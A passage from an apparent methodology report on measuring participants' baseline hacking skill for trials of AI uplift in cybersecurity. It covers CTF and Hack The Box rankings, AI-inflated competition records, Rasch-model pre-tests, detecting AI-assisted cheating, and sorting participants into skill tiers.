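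The OSCP exam and the alternative entry test need to be about equally hard. If the test is much easier, people who enter through it will be less skilled on average than OSCP holders, and the trial will include weaker participants than its entry rule implies. Researchers can check the test's difficulty by asking a few OSCP holders to take it before recruitment begins.

Accepting either a certification or a passing test score settles whom to admit, but it doesn't give researchers a common scale of skill. Certification holders who skip the test have no score, so researchers can't tell whether a particular holder is better than a non-holder who scored near the top. To estimate uplift separately for novices and experts, researchers still need to give everyone the same test, although they can admit holders whatever they score.

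## Capture-the-flag rankings and platform records

Researchers can use competition results to grade people more finely than a certificate allows, since a certificate shows only that someone passed. CTF competitions publish their scoreboards, and training platforms keep a profile of what each user has solved. Researchers can ask applicants for their account names, check that they own the accounts, and convert the results into a skill score, such as the highest rank a person has reached or the percentage of teams they beat in an event. This takes a few minutes per applicant. How well the score measures baseline skill depends on how the site calculates its rankings and, increasingly, on how much of the hacking was done by AI.

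### How CTFtime rates teams

CTFtime is a website that combines results from many competitions into a yearly rating for each team. Its published results fit this formula for a single event:

rating points = weight × (team's points ÷ winner's points + 1 ÷ team's place)

The weight is meant to reflect the event's quality. According to CTFtime, either its administrators set the weight or teams vote on it. The table applies the formula to four of the 663 teams in CTFtime's (2026) results for RITSEC CTF, a university-run competition with a weight of 48.64.

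| Place | Points in the event | Calculation | Rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,472 | 48.64 × (1 + 1) | 97.28 |
| 2 | 6,472 | 48.64 × (1 + 1/2) | 72.96 |
| 10 | 4,133 | 48.64 × (0.6386 + 1/10) | 35.93 |
| 100 | 1,066 | 48.64 × (0.1647 + 1/100) | 8.50 |

The top two teams had the same event score, but the winner received a third more rating points than the runner-up. The tenth team had 64% of the winner's score but only 37% of its rating points. The event score is therefore a better measure of how much a team could solve, since the rating exaggerates differences at the top.

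Only a team's ten best results count towards its yearly rating, which limits the reward for playing constantly but doesn't remove it. A team that wins two events like this one and enters no others that year gets 195 points, while a team that finishes tenth in ten of them gets 359.

### How Hack The Box ranks individuals

Hack The Box is a training platform where people practise breaking into deliberately vulnerable machines. It ranks individuals, which makes its records easier to use in a trial. Hack The Box's *Introduction to HTB Labs* bases the rank on "ownership", the share of the current machines and challenges that a user has solved:

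ownership = (S + U/2 + C/10) ÷ (M + M/2 + K/10)

Here S is the number of machines the user fully controls, U is the number on which they gained an ordinary user's access, and C is the number of smaller challenges they solved. M and K are the numbers of machines and challenges currently available. Everyone starts as a "Noob" and becomes a "Script Kiddie" above 5%, "Hacker" above 20%, "Pro Hacker" above 45%, "Elite Hacker" above 70%, "Guru" above 90% and "Omniscient" at 100%.

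Suppose 20 machines and 100 challenges are available. Someone who fully compromises eight machines and solves 20 challenges has an ownership of (8 + 4 + 2) ÷ (20 + 10 + 10), or 35%, and ranks as a Hacker. The formula ignores difficulty, so they get the same rank whether they chose the eight easiest machines or the eight hardest. The highest ranks require hard machines because there aren't enough easy ones.

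Each week the platform adds one machine and retires another, and retired machines no longer count towards ownership. To climb the ranks, users therefore need enough free time to solve machines faster than the platform retires them. But users keep any rank they have earned, so a profile may show a peak from years ago. One user with the Omniscient rank wrote in the forum thread *Rank Distribution* that they could not reach it under the conditions newer users faced.

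Hack The Box also introduced a score called XP in April 2026. According to the company's *Make every step count with HTB XP* (2026), XP never goes down and reflects a user's total effort. Users also earn it from training courses. Before any bonuses, answering 53 questions in the most basic courses gives slightly more XP than taking over a machine of the highest difficulty. XP is therefore a poor measure of skill, and researchers who ask for "your Hack The Box level" may not know which score participants are reporting.

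### What rankings miss

A team's result reveals little about any one member. CTFtime's *For organizers* says the site lists only team competitions, and some events allow teams of any size. If ten people each have an independent 20% chance of solving a challenge, at least one of them will solve it 89% of the time. A weak member of a large team can thus have a better record than a strong hacker who plays alone. niklasb's *ctf glicko2* tries to correct for changes in team size with an alternative rating that compares only the top teams at each event. This rating compares teams more fairly but can't rate individuals, so researchers would still have to ask what each person solved.

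Mixed competitions also undervalue specialists who play alone. Suppose a competition has six equally valuable categories, one of them web hacking. Someone who solves every web challenge and nothing else gets 17% of the points, half as many as someone who solves the easiest third of each category. In a trial of web tasks, the specialist would probably do better. Researchers can avoid this mistake by counting solves only in the categories the trial uses.

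Many capable professionals have no competition record. They may have families, other hobbies or no desire to do similar work in their free time. The challenges can also differ from professional work. *HackTheBox (HTB) thoughts as Guru Rank* (2018), by a full-time penetration tester, says some of the platform's machines are unlike anything in real engagements. The post quotes another user who would treat a CTF history as a sign of willingness to learn outside work, not of skill. A strong record from before AI could solve the challenges is good evidence that someone can hack, but researchers should treat a missing record as missing data, not as a score of zero.

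### How AI has altered the records

Carnegie Mellon University's CyLab runs picoCTF, a large online competition aimed mainly at students. In *Skill or Shortcut?* (2026), Kearns, Jones and colleagues compared the competition's results from 2021 to 2026. The table shows how the top of the scoreboard changed.

| Year | Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6–50 | Points between 1st and 50th place |
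|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 |

In 2026 the top 50 teams solved every challenge, so only their finishing times separated them. Because of this ceiling effect, researchers can't use those scores to tell an outstanding team from a good one.

In the CyLab study, Kearns and colleagues looked at people who competed in more than one year on the same account and counted how many reached a higher score percentile the second time. Of the 800 people who returned in 2022, 84% improved, compared with 41% of the 3,824 whose second competition came after 2023. With samples this large, chance would move this 43-point gap by only about three points either way.

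The gap may not reflect a decline in learning. A percentile ranks a player against everyone else, so a returning player who has learned a lot will still fall if others improve more, with or without AI. The earlier group also comes from a single pair of years, and picoCTF expanded its beginner track in 2022, which could have shifted returning players' percentiles even if their skill didn't change. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that the later group was probably less specialised. They argue that a stronger field can't explain the whole gap and that reliance on AI may have kept people from learning, but they could not observe who used AI.

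The other headline figure is the median time to the first solve of a hard challenge, which was five minutes in 2026, down from between 40 and 340 minutes in the previous five years. CyLab timed each hard challenge from the start of the competition until anyone solved it, then took the median. The figure therefore describes the fastest of 14,286 participants on each challenge, not a typical student, and a single team with a good AI agent could have produced it. The mean was 29 minutes because a few challenges took much longer.

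Easier challenges, leaked answers or stronger entrants could also produce faster solves. Kearns and colleagues say difficulty stayed stable but give no independent measure of it. Their case against leaks is stronger. Leaked answers usually cause a late burst of solves among weaker players, whereas the 2026 solves came immediately and from top players. They also reject an influx of talent as the explanation, because returning players would have improved as well. But those players' percentiles would fall if stronger newcomers arrived, so the evidence doesn't rule out an influx. AI is still the most likely main cause, since an influx of talent would have to be enormous to cut the median time from about 40 minutes to five in one year.

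Hack The Box's annual competition for companies shows a similar but less clear change. According to Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, two teams solved every challenge in 2024, three in 2025 and 15 in 2026. The number and mix of challenges changed between years, so the 2026 set may have been easier to finish. The median solve time, measured from the start of the competition, also fell from 1,564 minutes in 2024 to 978 in 2025 and 827 in 2026. Most of that drop came between 2024 and 2025, a year before the jump in teams solving every challenge, which suggests that more than one thing was changing.

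In the 2026 event, 17 of the top 25 teams had registered an account for an AI agent. Across the whole event, 54 teams had such accounts. These accounts earned only 4.6% of all points, but that figure excludes points people earned by using AI through their own accounts. The agents may have helped teams reach the top, or the best teams may have been the first to adopt them.

The organisers of RITSEC CTF 2026, who barred players from using AI to solve challenges, found more direct evidence of AI use. They disqualified 28 of the 36 teams from CTFtime's top 50 that took part, according to sylvie.fyi (2026), the blog of the organiser in charge of the challenges. Many of the teams disqualified from the event had submitted false flags of a kind that language models invent when they can't find the real one.

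### What a recent rank measures

A recent rank may measure how well a person performs with AI rather than their baseline skill. A security consultant writing in Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) came fifth in a competition while playing alone, and estimated that without AI they would have come 75th a year later. Rank can also depend on how much a team spends on AI. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) reports that one team spent about $8,000 on it during a single event.

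Ranks earned with AI can hide skill levelling in a trial. Suppose AI raises ordinary novices' success rate from 10% to 40% and leaves experts at 80%. Now suppose half of the expert tier are really novices who earned high ranks with AI. They are unusually good at using it, so it raises their success rate from 10% to 70%. The expert tier's average then rises from 45% to 75%. This apparent uplift of 30 points is the same as for ordinary novices, so the researchers would conclude that AI helps both tiers equally.

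Honest players' records are also affected. camel4.dev's *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (2026) describes another university competition that barred AI. Its organisers banned 65 teams, some of them for other kinds of cheating. Most of the teams were banned because of one member, and the other members had usually followed the rules. Strong hackers who refuse to use AI may now rank lower than they used to or stop competing. In kabir.au's *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), a former member of a top-ten team says several leading teams now play with far fewer people or not at all.

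### Finding records that AI has not inflated

Researchers could count only results from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This would exclude nearly all AI assistance, but the records would be four years old. Someone who was a beginner then may be an expert now, and people who started later would have no record. A later cut-off would keep more people, but researchers would have to check whether AI could have produced a good result at each event. Anthropic entered Claude in several competitions in 2025. It finished in the top 3% of picoCTF but solved nothing in two much harder events, PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier. A good result in either of those in spring 2025 would have been difficult to get from AI alone. This no longer holds for hard competitions in general. Macaulay and colleagues report that at the 2026 DiceCTF qualifiers, language models solved all but one challenge in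 a category that players had considered among the hardest anywhere.

Results from supervised, in-person finals are more trustworthy. Organisers can watch players and inspect network traffic, which is how those at one British final caught a competitor who had reached an AI feature through a search page. But few people reach a final, so these records can't separate novices from intermediates. Teams also usually qualify online, where AI use is hard to police. A strong hacker who refuses to use AI may never reach the final, and some finalists may have needed it to qualify. Finals are often team events too, so their results don't identify individual ability.

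Online events that bar AI include more people but offer weaker guarantees that players didn't use it. RITSEC's organisers had time to check only about the top 50 teams overall and the leading university teams, so a mid-ranked team could still have relied heavily on AI. KalmarCTF instead let teams declare that they used little AI and ranked them separately, without prizes. Those teams had almost nothing to gain by lying, so their past results are more believable than a claim made while applying for a paid study. However, few teams may enter a division without prizes.

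RITSEC's organisers also asked suspicious teams to explain their solutions. Teams that had done the work gave enthusiastic accounts with opinions about the challenge, while most of the others sent polished text that AI had evidently written. Researchers could similarly ask applicants on a video call to explain a challenge they solved themselves, which would also help establish what an individual team member can do. However, these calls would take up an expert's time, and an applicant could have learned the explanation from the AI that solved the challenge.

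## Hands-on and written pre-tests

Researchers who don't want to rely on old records or other organisations' exams can test participants themselves. A pre-test measures everyone on the same scale, under conditions the researchers control. It can be a written quiz, a set of hands-on challenges or both. Test designers call each question or challenge an item.

### Choosing the skills

To design a pre-test, researchers can start with the trial's tasks, list what a person must know and do to finish each one without AI, and then write items for the skills that come up most often. The trial by Aguirre and colleagues included challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. A pre-test with only website challenges would have missed much of what these required.

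### Matching difficulty to ability

Items also need to suit the people taking the test. The Rasch model, which Bergersen, Sjøberg and Dybå (2014), in *Construction and Validation of an Instrument for Measuring Programming Skill*, used to score programmers, shows why. It gives the chance that a person solves an item as:

P(solve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability and b is the item's difficulty. Both are on the same scale. *Face Identification Proficiency Test Designed Using Item Response Theory* (2021) points out that this lets researchers compare them directly. Someone whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. One unit more ability raises the chance to 73%, and one unit less lowers it to 27%.

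An item is most informative when its result is hardest to predict. In the Rasch model, an item provides P × (1 − P) units of information, where P is the person's chance of success. This peaks at 0.25 when P is 50%. The standard error, or typical error, of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Six items at the ideal difficulty provide 1.5 units, which gives a standard error of about 0.82. Sixteen provide 4 units, which reduces it to 0.5. The table shows how quickly an item becomes less informative as its difficulty moves away from the person's ability.

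| Distance between ability and difficulty | Chance of solving (item too hard / too easy) | Information per item | Items needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 16 |
| 1 | 27% / 73% | 0.197 | 21 |
| 2 | 12% / 88% | 0.105 | 39 |
| 3 | 5% / 95% | 0.045 | 89 |
| 5 | 0.7% / 99.3% | 0.007 | 602 |

A few very hard challenges rarely separate novices. Suppose two novices have abilities of −2 and −1, and the pre-test consists of six challenges with a difficulty of 3. Their chances of solving each challenge are 0.7% and 1.8%, so both will score zero 86% of the time, and the better novice will score higher only about 10% of the time. If the six challenges instead have a difficulty of −1.5, the chances are 38% and 62%, and the better novice will score higher 72% of the time. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, nearly everyone failed the harder attack chains with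 or without AI, so those chains would have made a poor pre-test for the same people.

The best mix of difficulties depends on how the researchers will use the scores. In an entry test, most items should be about as difficult as the threshold. A test that sorts people into several skill tiers needs a wider spread. Six items with a difficulty of 0 measure a person of average ability (0) with a standard error of 0.82 and a novice (−3) with a standard error of 1.92. Spreading the six difficulties evenly from −2.5 to 2.5 raises the error for the average person to 1.05 and lowers it for the novice to 1.42.

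An adaptive test can avoid much of this compromise by choosing each person's next item based on how they did on earlier ones. *Smart Environment for Adaptive Learning of Cybersecurity Skills* (2023) describes a training platform that assigns students easier or harder versions of hands-on tasks. The platform bases its choice on their earlier tasks as well as an initial questionnaire, because the questionnaire alone may not capture what they can do. However, an adaptive pre-test needs a larger pool of items, and a single hands-on challenge may take so long that there is little time to adapt.

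The Rasch model also assumes that nobody solves an item by guessing and that all items separate strong people from weak ones equally well. Other models add a parameter for each of these properties but need more data to estimate them. The Rasch model further assumes that, for a person of given ability, solving one item doesn't affect the chance of solving another. The steps of an attack chain break this assumption because failing one step blocks the later ones. Ten linked steps can thus provide much less information than ten separate challenges. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) cites a warning that, in some physics education studies, researchers claimed to have a Rasch scale but had misapplied the theory. Researchers should check that the model fits their results before trusting its standard errors.

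### Quizzes or hands-on challenges

A quiz tests what people know, while a hands-on challenge tests whether they can use it. Guessing is also a bigger problem in quizzes, because a person who picks at random among four options will be right a quarter of the time, but nobody is likely to guess the flag in a hands-on challenge.

The main advantage of a quiz is speed. *Do you really code?* describes a study of Android developers that first screened people with a short programming task. After complaints that the task took too long, the researchers switched to five multiple-choice questions and required three correct answers. If each question had four options, about one in ten people who guessed every answer would have passed.

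Suppose researchers have an hour for a pre-test, enough for either 60 quiz questions or three hacking challenges, all at the ideal difficulty, and abilities in the group have a standard deviation of 1 on the Rasch scale. The quiz has a reliability of 0.94 and the set of challenges only 0.43, but the quiz measures knowledge rather than the ability to carry out attacks. If knowledge correlates with that ability at 0.6, quiz scores correlate with it at 0.58 and challenge scores at 0.65. The quiz is the better choice only if the correlation between knowledge and ability is above about 0.68. Nobody seems to have measured this correlation well for hacking, so researchers would have to estimate it in a pilot.

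Researchers can also get more information from each challenge by placing several flags in it, so that someone who gets halfway receives partial credit. They can also give everyone a short quiz and give a hands-on test only to those who pass. This spares beginners a frustrating hour, but it screens out people with strong practical skills whose textbook knowledge is too patchy to pass the quiz.

### Piloting the items and setting a time limit

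Designers are often wrong about which questions will work. In *Do you really code?*, the researchers listed obscure programming languages, nearly all invented, and expected people who were bluffing to claim experience with some. But 40 of the 47 non-programmers paid to pose as programmers avoided the fake names. Other questions were too hard for some programmers. Of 50, 15 failed a question about hexadecimal numbers and ten failed one about how long an algorithm takes to run. The researchers looked mainly for questions that at least 98% of programmers and at most 40% of non-programmers answered correctly.

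That rule suits a test that only has to separate two groups. For a test that ranks people, *Assessing student learning in quantum computing* (2026) recommends items that 30% to 90% of pilot participants answer correctly and that have a correlation of at least 0.2 with people's scores on the remaining items. A low correlation can mean that a question is ambiguous, or that strong people get it wrong because they read too much into it. A hacking pre-test for a mixed group may still need a few items outside the 30–90% range, since a challenge that only 10% of the group can solve may be ideal for separating experts.

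Small pilots can identify broken items but can't measure difficulty precisely. If 15 of 30 people solve a challenge, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 32% to 68%. In a pilot of that size, an item whose true correlation with the rest of the test is 0.2 could easily show a correlation near zero or above 0.5. Running several rounds helps because designers can fix obvious problems first and combine results for the items they don't change. *Design and First Results of a Psychometric Test* (2015) describes a Rasch-based test of basic programming that went through four rounds.

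A pilot also shows whether the time limit is reasonable. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study of whether AI helps developers fix vulnerabilities. In the pilot, eight PhD students had 20 minutes for each task, and 12 of the 32 attempts ran out of time. The researchers raised the limit to 30 minutes. If the limit is too short, a test measures speed more than skill, and a careful hacker who needs 22 minutes gets the same score as someone who would never have finished. Changing the limit also changes the difficulty of every item, so the last round of piloting should use the final limit.

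### Keeping AI out

People cheated on screening questions even before chatbots existed. When *Do you really code?* offered non-programmers €2 for each correct answer and let them search the internet, 76% correctly described what a compiler does, compared with 33% of a similar group without the bonus. Time limits were a reasonable defence until chatbots removed most of the protection they gave. A 30-second limit on a question about recursion would have stopped 28 of the 36 non-programmers who got it right, but it would also have rejected four of the 50 real programmers.

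Hands-on challenges are also vulnerable to AI use. In *Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Bakker and Hastings (2025) connected GPT-4o, already an old model, to a public hacking game for beginners. It solved 18 of the 25 levels compatible with their setup, and two more after small hints. The AI agents that Sperisen and colleagues tested in 2026 could do far more.

Some researchers have stopped using screening tests for this reason. *Context-aware Code Summary Generation* (2024), a study of programmers, instead mixed three questions with clear answers into the main task and removed four of 64 participants after quality checks. This wouldn't work in an uplift trial because the check would come after randomization, and people in the AI arm could use AI to pass it.

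The safest option is to supervise the pre-test in person, on computers that the researchers provide. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of their interview study, lists measures that practitioners suggest for keeping control arms away from AI, including restricted laptops and blocked websites. The same measures work for a pre-test. But blocking websites isn't enough if people use their own machines. One of the eight students in the pilot by Biolo and colleagues ignored the assigned chatbot and used a model installed on their own computer. Biolo and colleagues plan to disable copying and pasting during the tasks without AI, but participants could still read an answer off a phone and type it in.

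Recordings make cheating easier to detect. The experiment in *Battle Ground* logged every command and keystroke and recorded the screen. On average, the players' finished commands contained about 69 characters for every 100 keys they pressed, because people make typos and change their minds. A long command with no matching keystrokes must have been pasted. Pasting gives researchers a reason to check the video, but it doesn't prove AI use, since the players were allowed to consult public code and cheat sheets. Yu and colleagues recorded the screens of everyone in their penetration-testing trial, and a pre-test could use the same setup. These records wouldn't show a participant using a phone, so someone still has to watch the room.

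Researchers can also give people less reason to cheat. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the platform logged all use of its AI models, but participants could have used others elsewhere. The researchers thought this was unlikely because most people doing the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good results. Hourly pay helps less when passing the pre-test gets someone into a well-paid trial. Paskov and colleagues also list an amnesty, a period after a study when people can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. An amnesty straight after the pre-test would be even more useful, because anyone who confessed could take a different version under supervision and no one would have to be removed after randomization.

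### Scoring

Scoring a hands-on pre-test is easy if every challenge has a flag. Under the Rasch model, if everyone is given the same challenges, the number a person solves contains all the information the test gives about their ability, so it doesn't matter which ones they solved. Researchers should decide in advance how to treat hints and partial solutions, and keep the full scores even if they only need a pass mark.

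Scores from a short pre-test can be very rough. If someone solves four of six challenges, all with a difficulty of 0, the best estimate of their ability is the natural logarithm of 4/2, or 0.69. The standard error is about 0.87, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −1.0 to 2.4. A person at the bottom of that range would solve 27% of such challenges, and a person at the top would solve 92%.

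Someone who solves all six items has no finite ability estimate, because the model fits their results better the higher their ability is. The same problem occurs in reverse for someone who solves none. Researchers can add harder and easier items until few people get all or none right, or use a statistical method that pulls extreme estimates towards the group average.

Once a pilot has placed the items on one scale, the Rasch model also lets researchers compare people who took different items. Someone who solves half of a hard set gets a higher ability estimate than someone who solves half of an easy set. The items also form a bank from which researchers can draw many versions of the test. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* describes this as one of the model's practical advantages.

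### Two tests used as gates

The *Decoys in Cybersecurity* quiz had no such scale. Applicants needed seven correct answers, whichever ten of the 18 questions they received. Suppose six of the 18 questions were hard, and an applicant could answer only the other 12. The applicant would pass if the draw included no more than three hard questions, which would happen 56% of the time, so two applicants with the same knowledge could easily get different results. Drawing a fixed number of questions from each level of difficulty would remove most of this luck.

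The quiz was still adequate for selecting people with basic security knowledge to play a simplified hacking game, since the researchers explained the game's commands to everyone. They also gave the quiz before randomly assigning participants to different kinds of decoy, so the assignment couldn't affect who passed. The scores would have been much less useful for ranking people, because those who passed could only have scored 7, 8, 9 or 10, and their average was 8.4.

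The screening test that Biolo and colleagues plan is more troublesome. Each participant will first try two training tasks, one with AI and one without, and then four more tasks, two with AI and two without. The researchers will exclude anyone who passes neither training task, but only after they have assigned participants to one of two groups, which differ in which tasks allow AI.

Allowing AI in a training task changes what the gate measures. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of passing a training task alone and a 60% chance with AI. The developer would pass at least one of two tasks 19% of the time without AI, but 64% of the time with AI in one of them. The researchers intend the gate to check proficiency, but it would let in many people who can't do the work by themselves.

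The gate can also inflate the measured uplift, because it removes more of the people whom AI doesn't help. Suppose all participants succeed 10% of the time without AI. For half of them AI raises the success rate to 70%, and for the other half it does nothing, so the average uplift is 30 percentage points. The people AI helps have a 73% chance of passing the gate, and the others have a 19% chance. Among those who pass, the average uplift is about 48 points.

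Excluding people after assignment also risks post-treatment bias. If the first training task is much harder than the second, who passes will depend on which task they did with AI. The study's design limits this bias because everyone works both with and without AI, so excluding a person removes their results from both conditions. The same rule would be much worse in a trial with separate AI and control arms, because more weak participants would pass in the AI arm than in the control arm. Running both training tasks without AI, before assignment, would solve all of these problems.

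### Time, practice and leaked answers

Pre-tests take time, and some candidates drop out. More candidates abandoned Cedar Bunny, the GAMBiT project's hands-on test, than failed it. Quizzes are quicker, but people also leave after passing them. In *Decoys in Cybersecurity*, 23 of the 71 who passed did not go on to the main study, which lasted only an hour. Precise hands-on tests demand a lot of a professional's time. The programming test by Bergersen and colleagues took two days, and its 19 tasks, if scored only as solved or unsolved, would give a standard error of 0.46 at best. Paying people for their time on the pre-test, whether or not they pass, should reduce dropout.

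A less obvious drawback of pre-tests is that they give participants practice, though some of this practice is harmless or even helpful. In *Battle Ground*, eight of ten players typed more accurately after the first ten minutes, which may mean that they were still warming up until then. An unscored practice task lets people get used to the keyboard and software before the test begins, and that familiarity will help both arms later.

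Practice in the techniques that the trial tests is harder to justify. Biolo and colleagues plan two training tasks that involve the same types of vulnerability as two of the four main tasks, so participants will have seen similar fixes before. Suppose novices complete a task 10% of the time alone and 40% with AI, and practice raises only the unaided rate, to 20%. The uplift then falls from 30 percentage points to 20. Experts already knew the technique, so their uplift doesn't change, and the trial underestimates skill levelling. Researchers can reduce this problem by using different types of vulnerability in the pre-test and by not showing anyone the solutions.

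Answers can also leak, especially when recruitment lasts for months and participants know one another. If each applicant gets ten questions from a pool of 18, someone who learned the answers from one earlier applicant would already know between five and six of their ten on average. Two earlier applicants would bring that to about eight, enough to pass. With a pool of 100 questions, learning from one earlier applicant would give away only one question on average. Building that many hands-on challenges is expensive, so researchers may prefer to test everyone on the same day.

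When a trial recruits novices, skilled people can fail the pre-test on purpose. Careless pretenders may reveal themselves by failing easy challenges but solving a hard one. On the six challenges with difficulties from −2.5 to 2.5, someone with an ability of 1 has only about a 0.2% chance of failing both of the easiest, so a person who does that and still solves a hard one is worth checking. A careful pretender will solve nothing, like a true beginner. Researchers can search for a public competition record or a certificate, or admit people of every level so that nobody gains by failing.

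A bonus for each correct answer would also discourage deliberate failure, but it would give real novices a reason to use AI. Researchers should therefore offer one only if they can supervise the test.

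## Turning several measures into skill tiers

Researchers may have a test score, a certificate and a work history for each participant, and these can indicate different skill levels. Suppose a participant has worked in security for eight years, holds no certificate and scores 55 out of 100 on a pre-test where the average is 50. Researchers can assign this person to a skill tier using a fixed rule, a weighted sum or a regression, and the choice of method can change the tier.

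### A fixed rule

A fixed rule might count anyone who is certified or passed the pre-test as an expert. If the pass mark is 60, an uncertified candidate who scores lower is a novice, even with eight years of experience. The rule is easy to apply, and if researchers publish it in advance, readers can see that they didn't adjust it to suit the results.

*Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* recommends this kind of rule for admission, but it is riskier for sorting people into tiers. Suppose a novice has a 10% chance of passing the test by luck and, independently, a 10% chance of holding an old certificate. If either were enough, 19% of novices would be classified as experts. Requiring both would cut that to 1%, but would also reject many real experts. If 70% of experts pass the test and, independently, 50% are certified, only 35% meet both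 requirements.

### A weighted sum

A weighted sum lets strength on one measure make up for weakness on another. Suppose researchers give ten points per year of experience, up to 100, and 100 points for a certificate. They count anyone with a weighted total of at least 50 as an expert. The table compares the candidate with a newcomer under two sets of weights.

| | Test score | Years | Certificate | Total: test 50%, experience 30%, certificate 20% | Total: test 60%, experience 10%, certificate 30% |
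|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 55 | 8 | No | 51.5 (expert) | 41 (novice) |
| Newcomer | 85 | 2 | No | 48.5 (novice) | 53 (expert) |

Both sets of weights look plausible, but they put the two people in opposite tiers. The second set is easier to defend, because years of experience has been a poor predictor of performance in other fields.

Competition organisers face a similar choice. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest for teams using AI in which solving challenges counted for 50% of the score in 2024 and creativity for 30%. In 2025 the organisers swapped these weights. Other things being equal, a team with 90 points for solving and 40 for creativity would have beaten a team with the reverse scores in 2024 and lost to it in 2025. Organisers can reasonably change what they want to reward, but researchers who choose weights for a skill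 measure are making a claim about what predicts performance, which can be wrong.

The weights can also be misleading if some measures vary more than others. Suppose test scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and a weight of 50%, while experience scores have a standard deviation of 30 points and a weight of 30%. A difference of one standard deviation then changes the total by 2.5 points for test scores and 9 points for experience, so experience largely determines the ranking despite its smaller weight. Researchers can prevent this by dividing each measure by its standard deviation before applying the weights.

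### A regression

A regression estimates the weights from data on people who have done similar tasks without AI. Suppose a pilot produces this equation:

predicted completion rate (%) = 10 + 0.4 × test score + 0.5 × years + 15 if certified

The candidate's predicted rate is 10 + 22 + 4, or 36%, and the newcomer's is 45%. If experts are people who would complete at least 40% of the tasks alone, the candidate is a novice and the newcomer is an expert.

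The prediction is less precise than it looks. If the regression explains 20% of the variation in completion rates, and those rates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, its predictions are typically off by about 22 points. The candidate would still have a 43% chance of completing more than 40% of the tasks.

Regressions also need a lot of data. The GAMBiT researchers estimated from 61 participants that a skills test explained 5.2% of the variation beyond what OSCP status explained. In a sample of that size, ten measures unrelated to skill would explain about 17% of the variation by chance, on average. With a small pilot, researchers may do just as well by adding up two or three standardised measures with equal weights.

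Members of the trial's own control arm do the real tasks without AI, so their results can be used to fit the predictions, but this biases the estimated effect of AI in each tier. A control participant who has a bad day lowers the predictions for similar people, including their own. Unlucky control participants therefore tend to land in the lower tier, while luck in the AI arm doesn't affect who goes in which tier. AI then appears to help the lower tier more than it does and the upper tier less, which looks like skill levelling. Researchers can avoid this by using a separate pilot, or by predicting each control participant's result from a regression that leaves that person out.

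### Where to cut

A weighted sum or a regression gives each person a score, but researchers still have to decide where novices end and experts begin. One option is to base the cutoff on a criterion chosen in advance, such as whether a person could do the task alone. Researchers could then look for the pre-test score above which most pilot participants finish the task without AI.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, used cutoffs of this kind in a trial of whether AI helps non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For the chemical part, participants needed at least one completed college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, but could not have finished a degree in one. Anyone can apply the same definition to another group, but it describes education,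 and two people with the same coursework may differ greatly in ability.

The other common option is to split the sample at its median and call the lower half novices and the upper half experts. "Novice" then means something different in every study. Suppose AI raises the task completion rate by 30 percentage points for anyone who would complete less than 30% of the tasks alone, and doesn't change it for anyone else. Three trials of this AI each split their participants at the median.

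| Participants | Completion rates without AI | Uplift for "novices" | Uplift for "experts" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | All below 30% | 30 points | 30 points |
| Mixed | Lower half below 30%, upper half above | 30 points | 0 |
| Professionals | All above 30% | 0 | 0 |

Only the mixed trial finds skill levelling. The other two find that AI helps both tiers equally or helps neither.

Clustering, in which an algorithm groups people with similar answers, has the same weakness because the groups depend on who took part. *Understanding Cybersecurity Skill Levels Through Psychological Measures* (Oh, Chen and colleagues, 2025) clusters hackers by their answers to questionnaires about personal traits.

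A median cut does produce equal tiers, which give the most precise comparison for a given number of participants. With an 80–20 split, the standard error of the difference between tiers is 25% larger than with equal tiers, and with a 95–5 split it is 2.3 times as large. Cuts based on meaning can easily produce splits this uneven. Yu and colleagues sorted their 40 penetration testers into four levels, from R1 (some practical project experience) to R4 (extensive real-world experience). Twenty people were at R3 and only two at R1, one in each arm, so the trial provided almost no evidence about uplift at the lowest level.

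Researchers can get both advantages by deciding in advance where to divide the tiers and recruiting until each tier is full. They should also report how each tier in the control arm performed, so readers can see what "novice" meant, because labels alone are a poor guide to skill. In a trial about attackers below expert level, for example, Aguirre and colleagues compared novices with "technical" participants.

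### When people end up in the wrong tier

Misplacing people shrinks the apparent gap in performance between tiers, just as it shrinks the gap in uplift. Suppose real novices complete 20% of the tasks and real experts 70%, a gap of 50 percentage points. The tiers are the same size, and the researchers put one person in five from each into the other. The results for the tiers as labelled are:

- novices: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 70% = 30%
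- experts: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

The gap appears to be 30 points. To detect the smaller gap equally well, a trial would need about 2.8 times as many participants.

Unequal tiers make the problem worse. With 80 novices and 20 experts, the same error rate puts 16 novices in the expert tier alongside only 16 real experts. The labelled experts then complete 45% of the tasks and the labelled novices 23%, so a true gap of 50 points appears as 22 points.

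These examples assume that the people in the wrong tier are typical of the tier they came from. In practice, most errors involve people near the cut, who differ little from those just across it, so misplacing them shrinks the gap less. If skill follows a bell curve, if performance rises steadily with skill, and if researchers cut at the median, a measure that misplaces one person in five correlates at about 0.81 with true skill. The gap then shrinks from 50 points to about 40.

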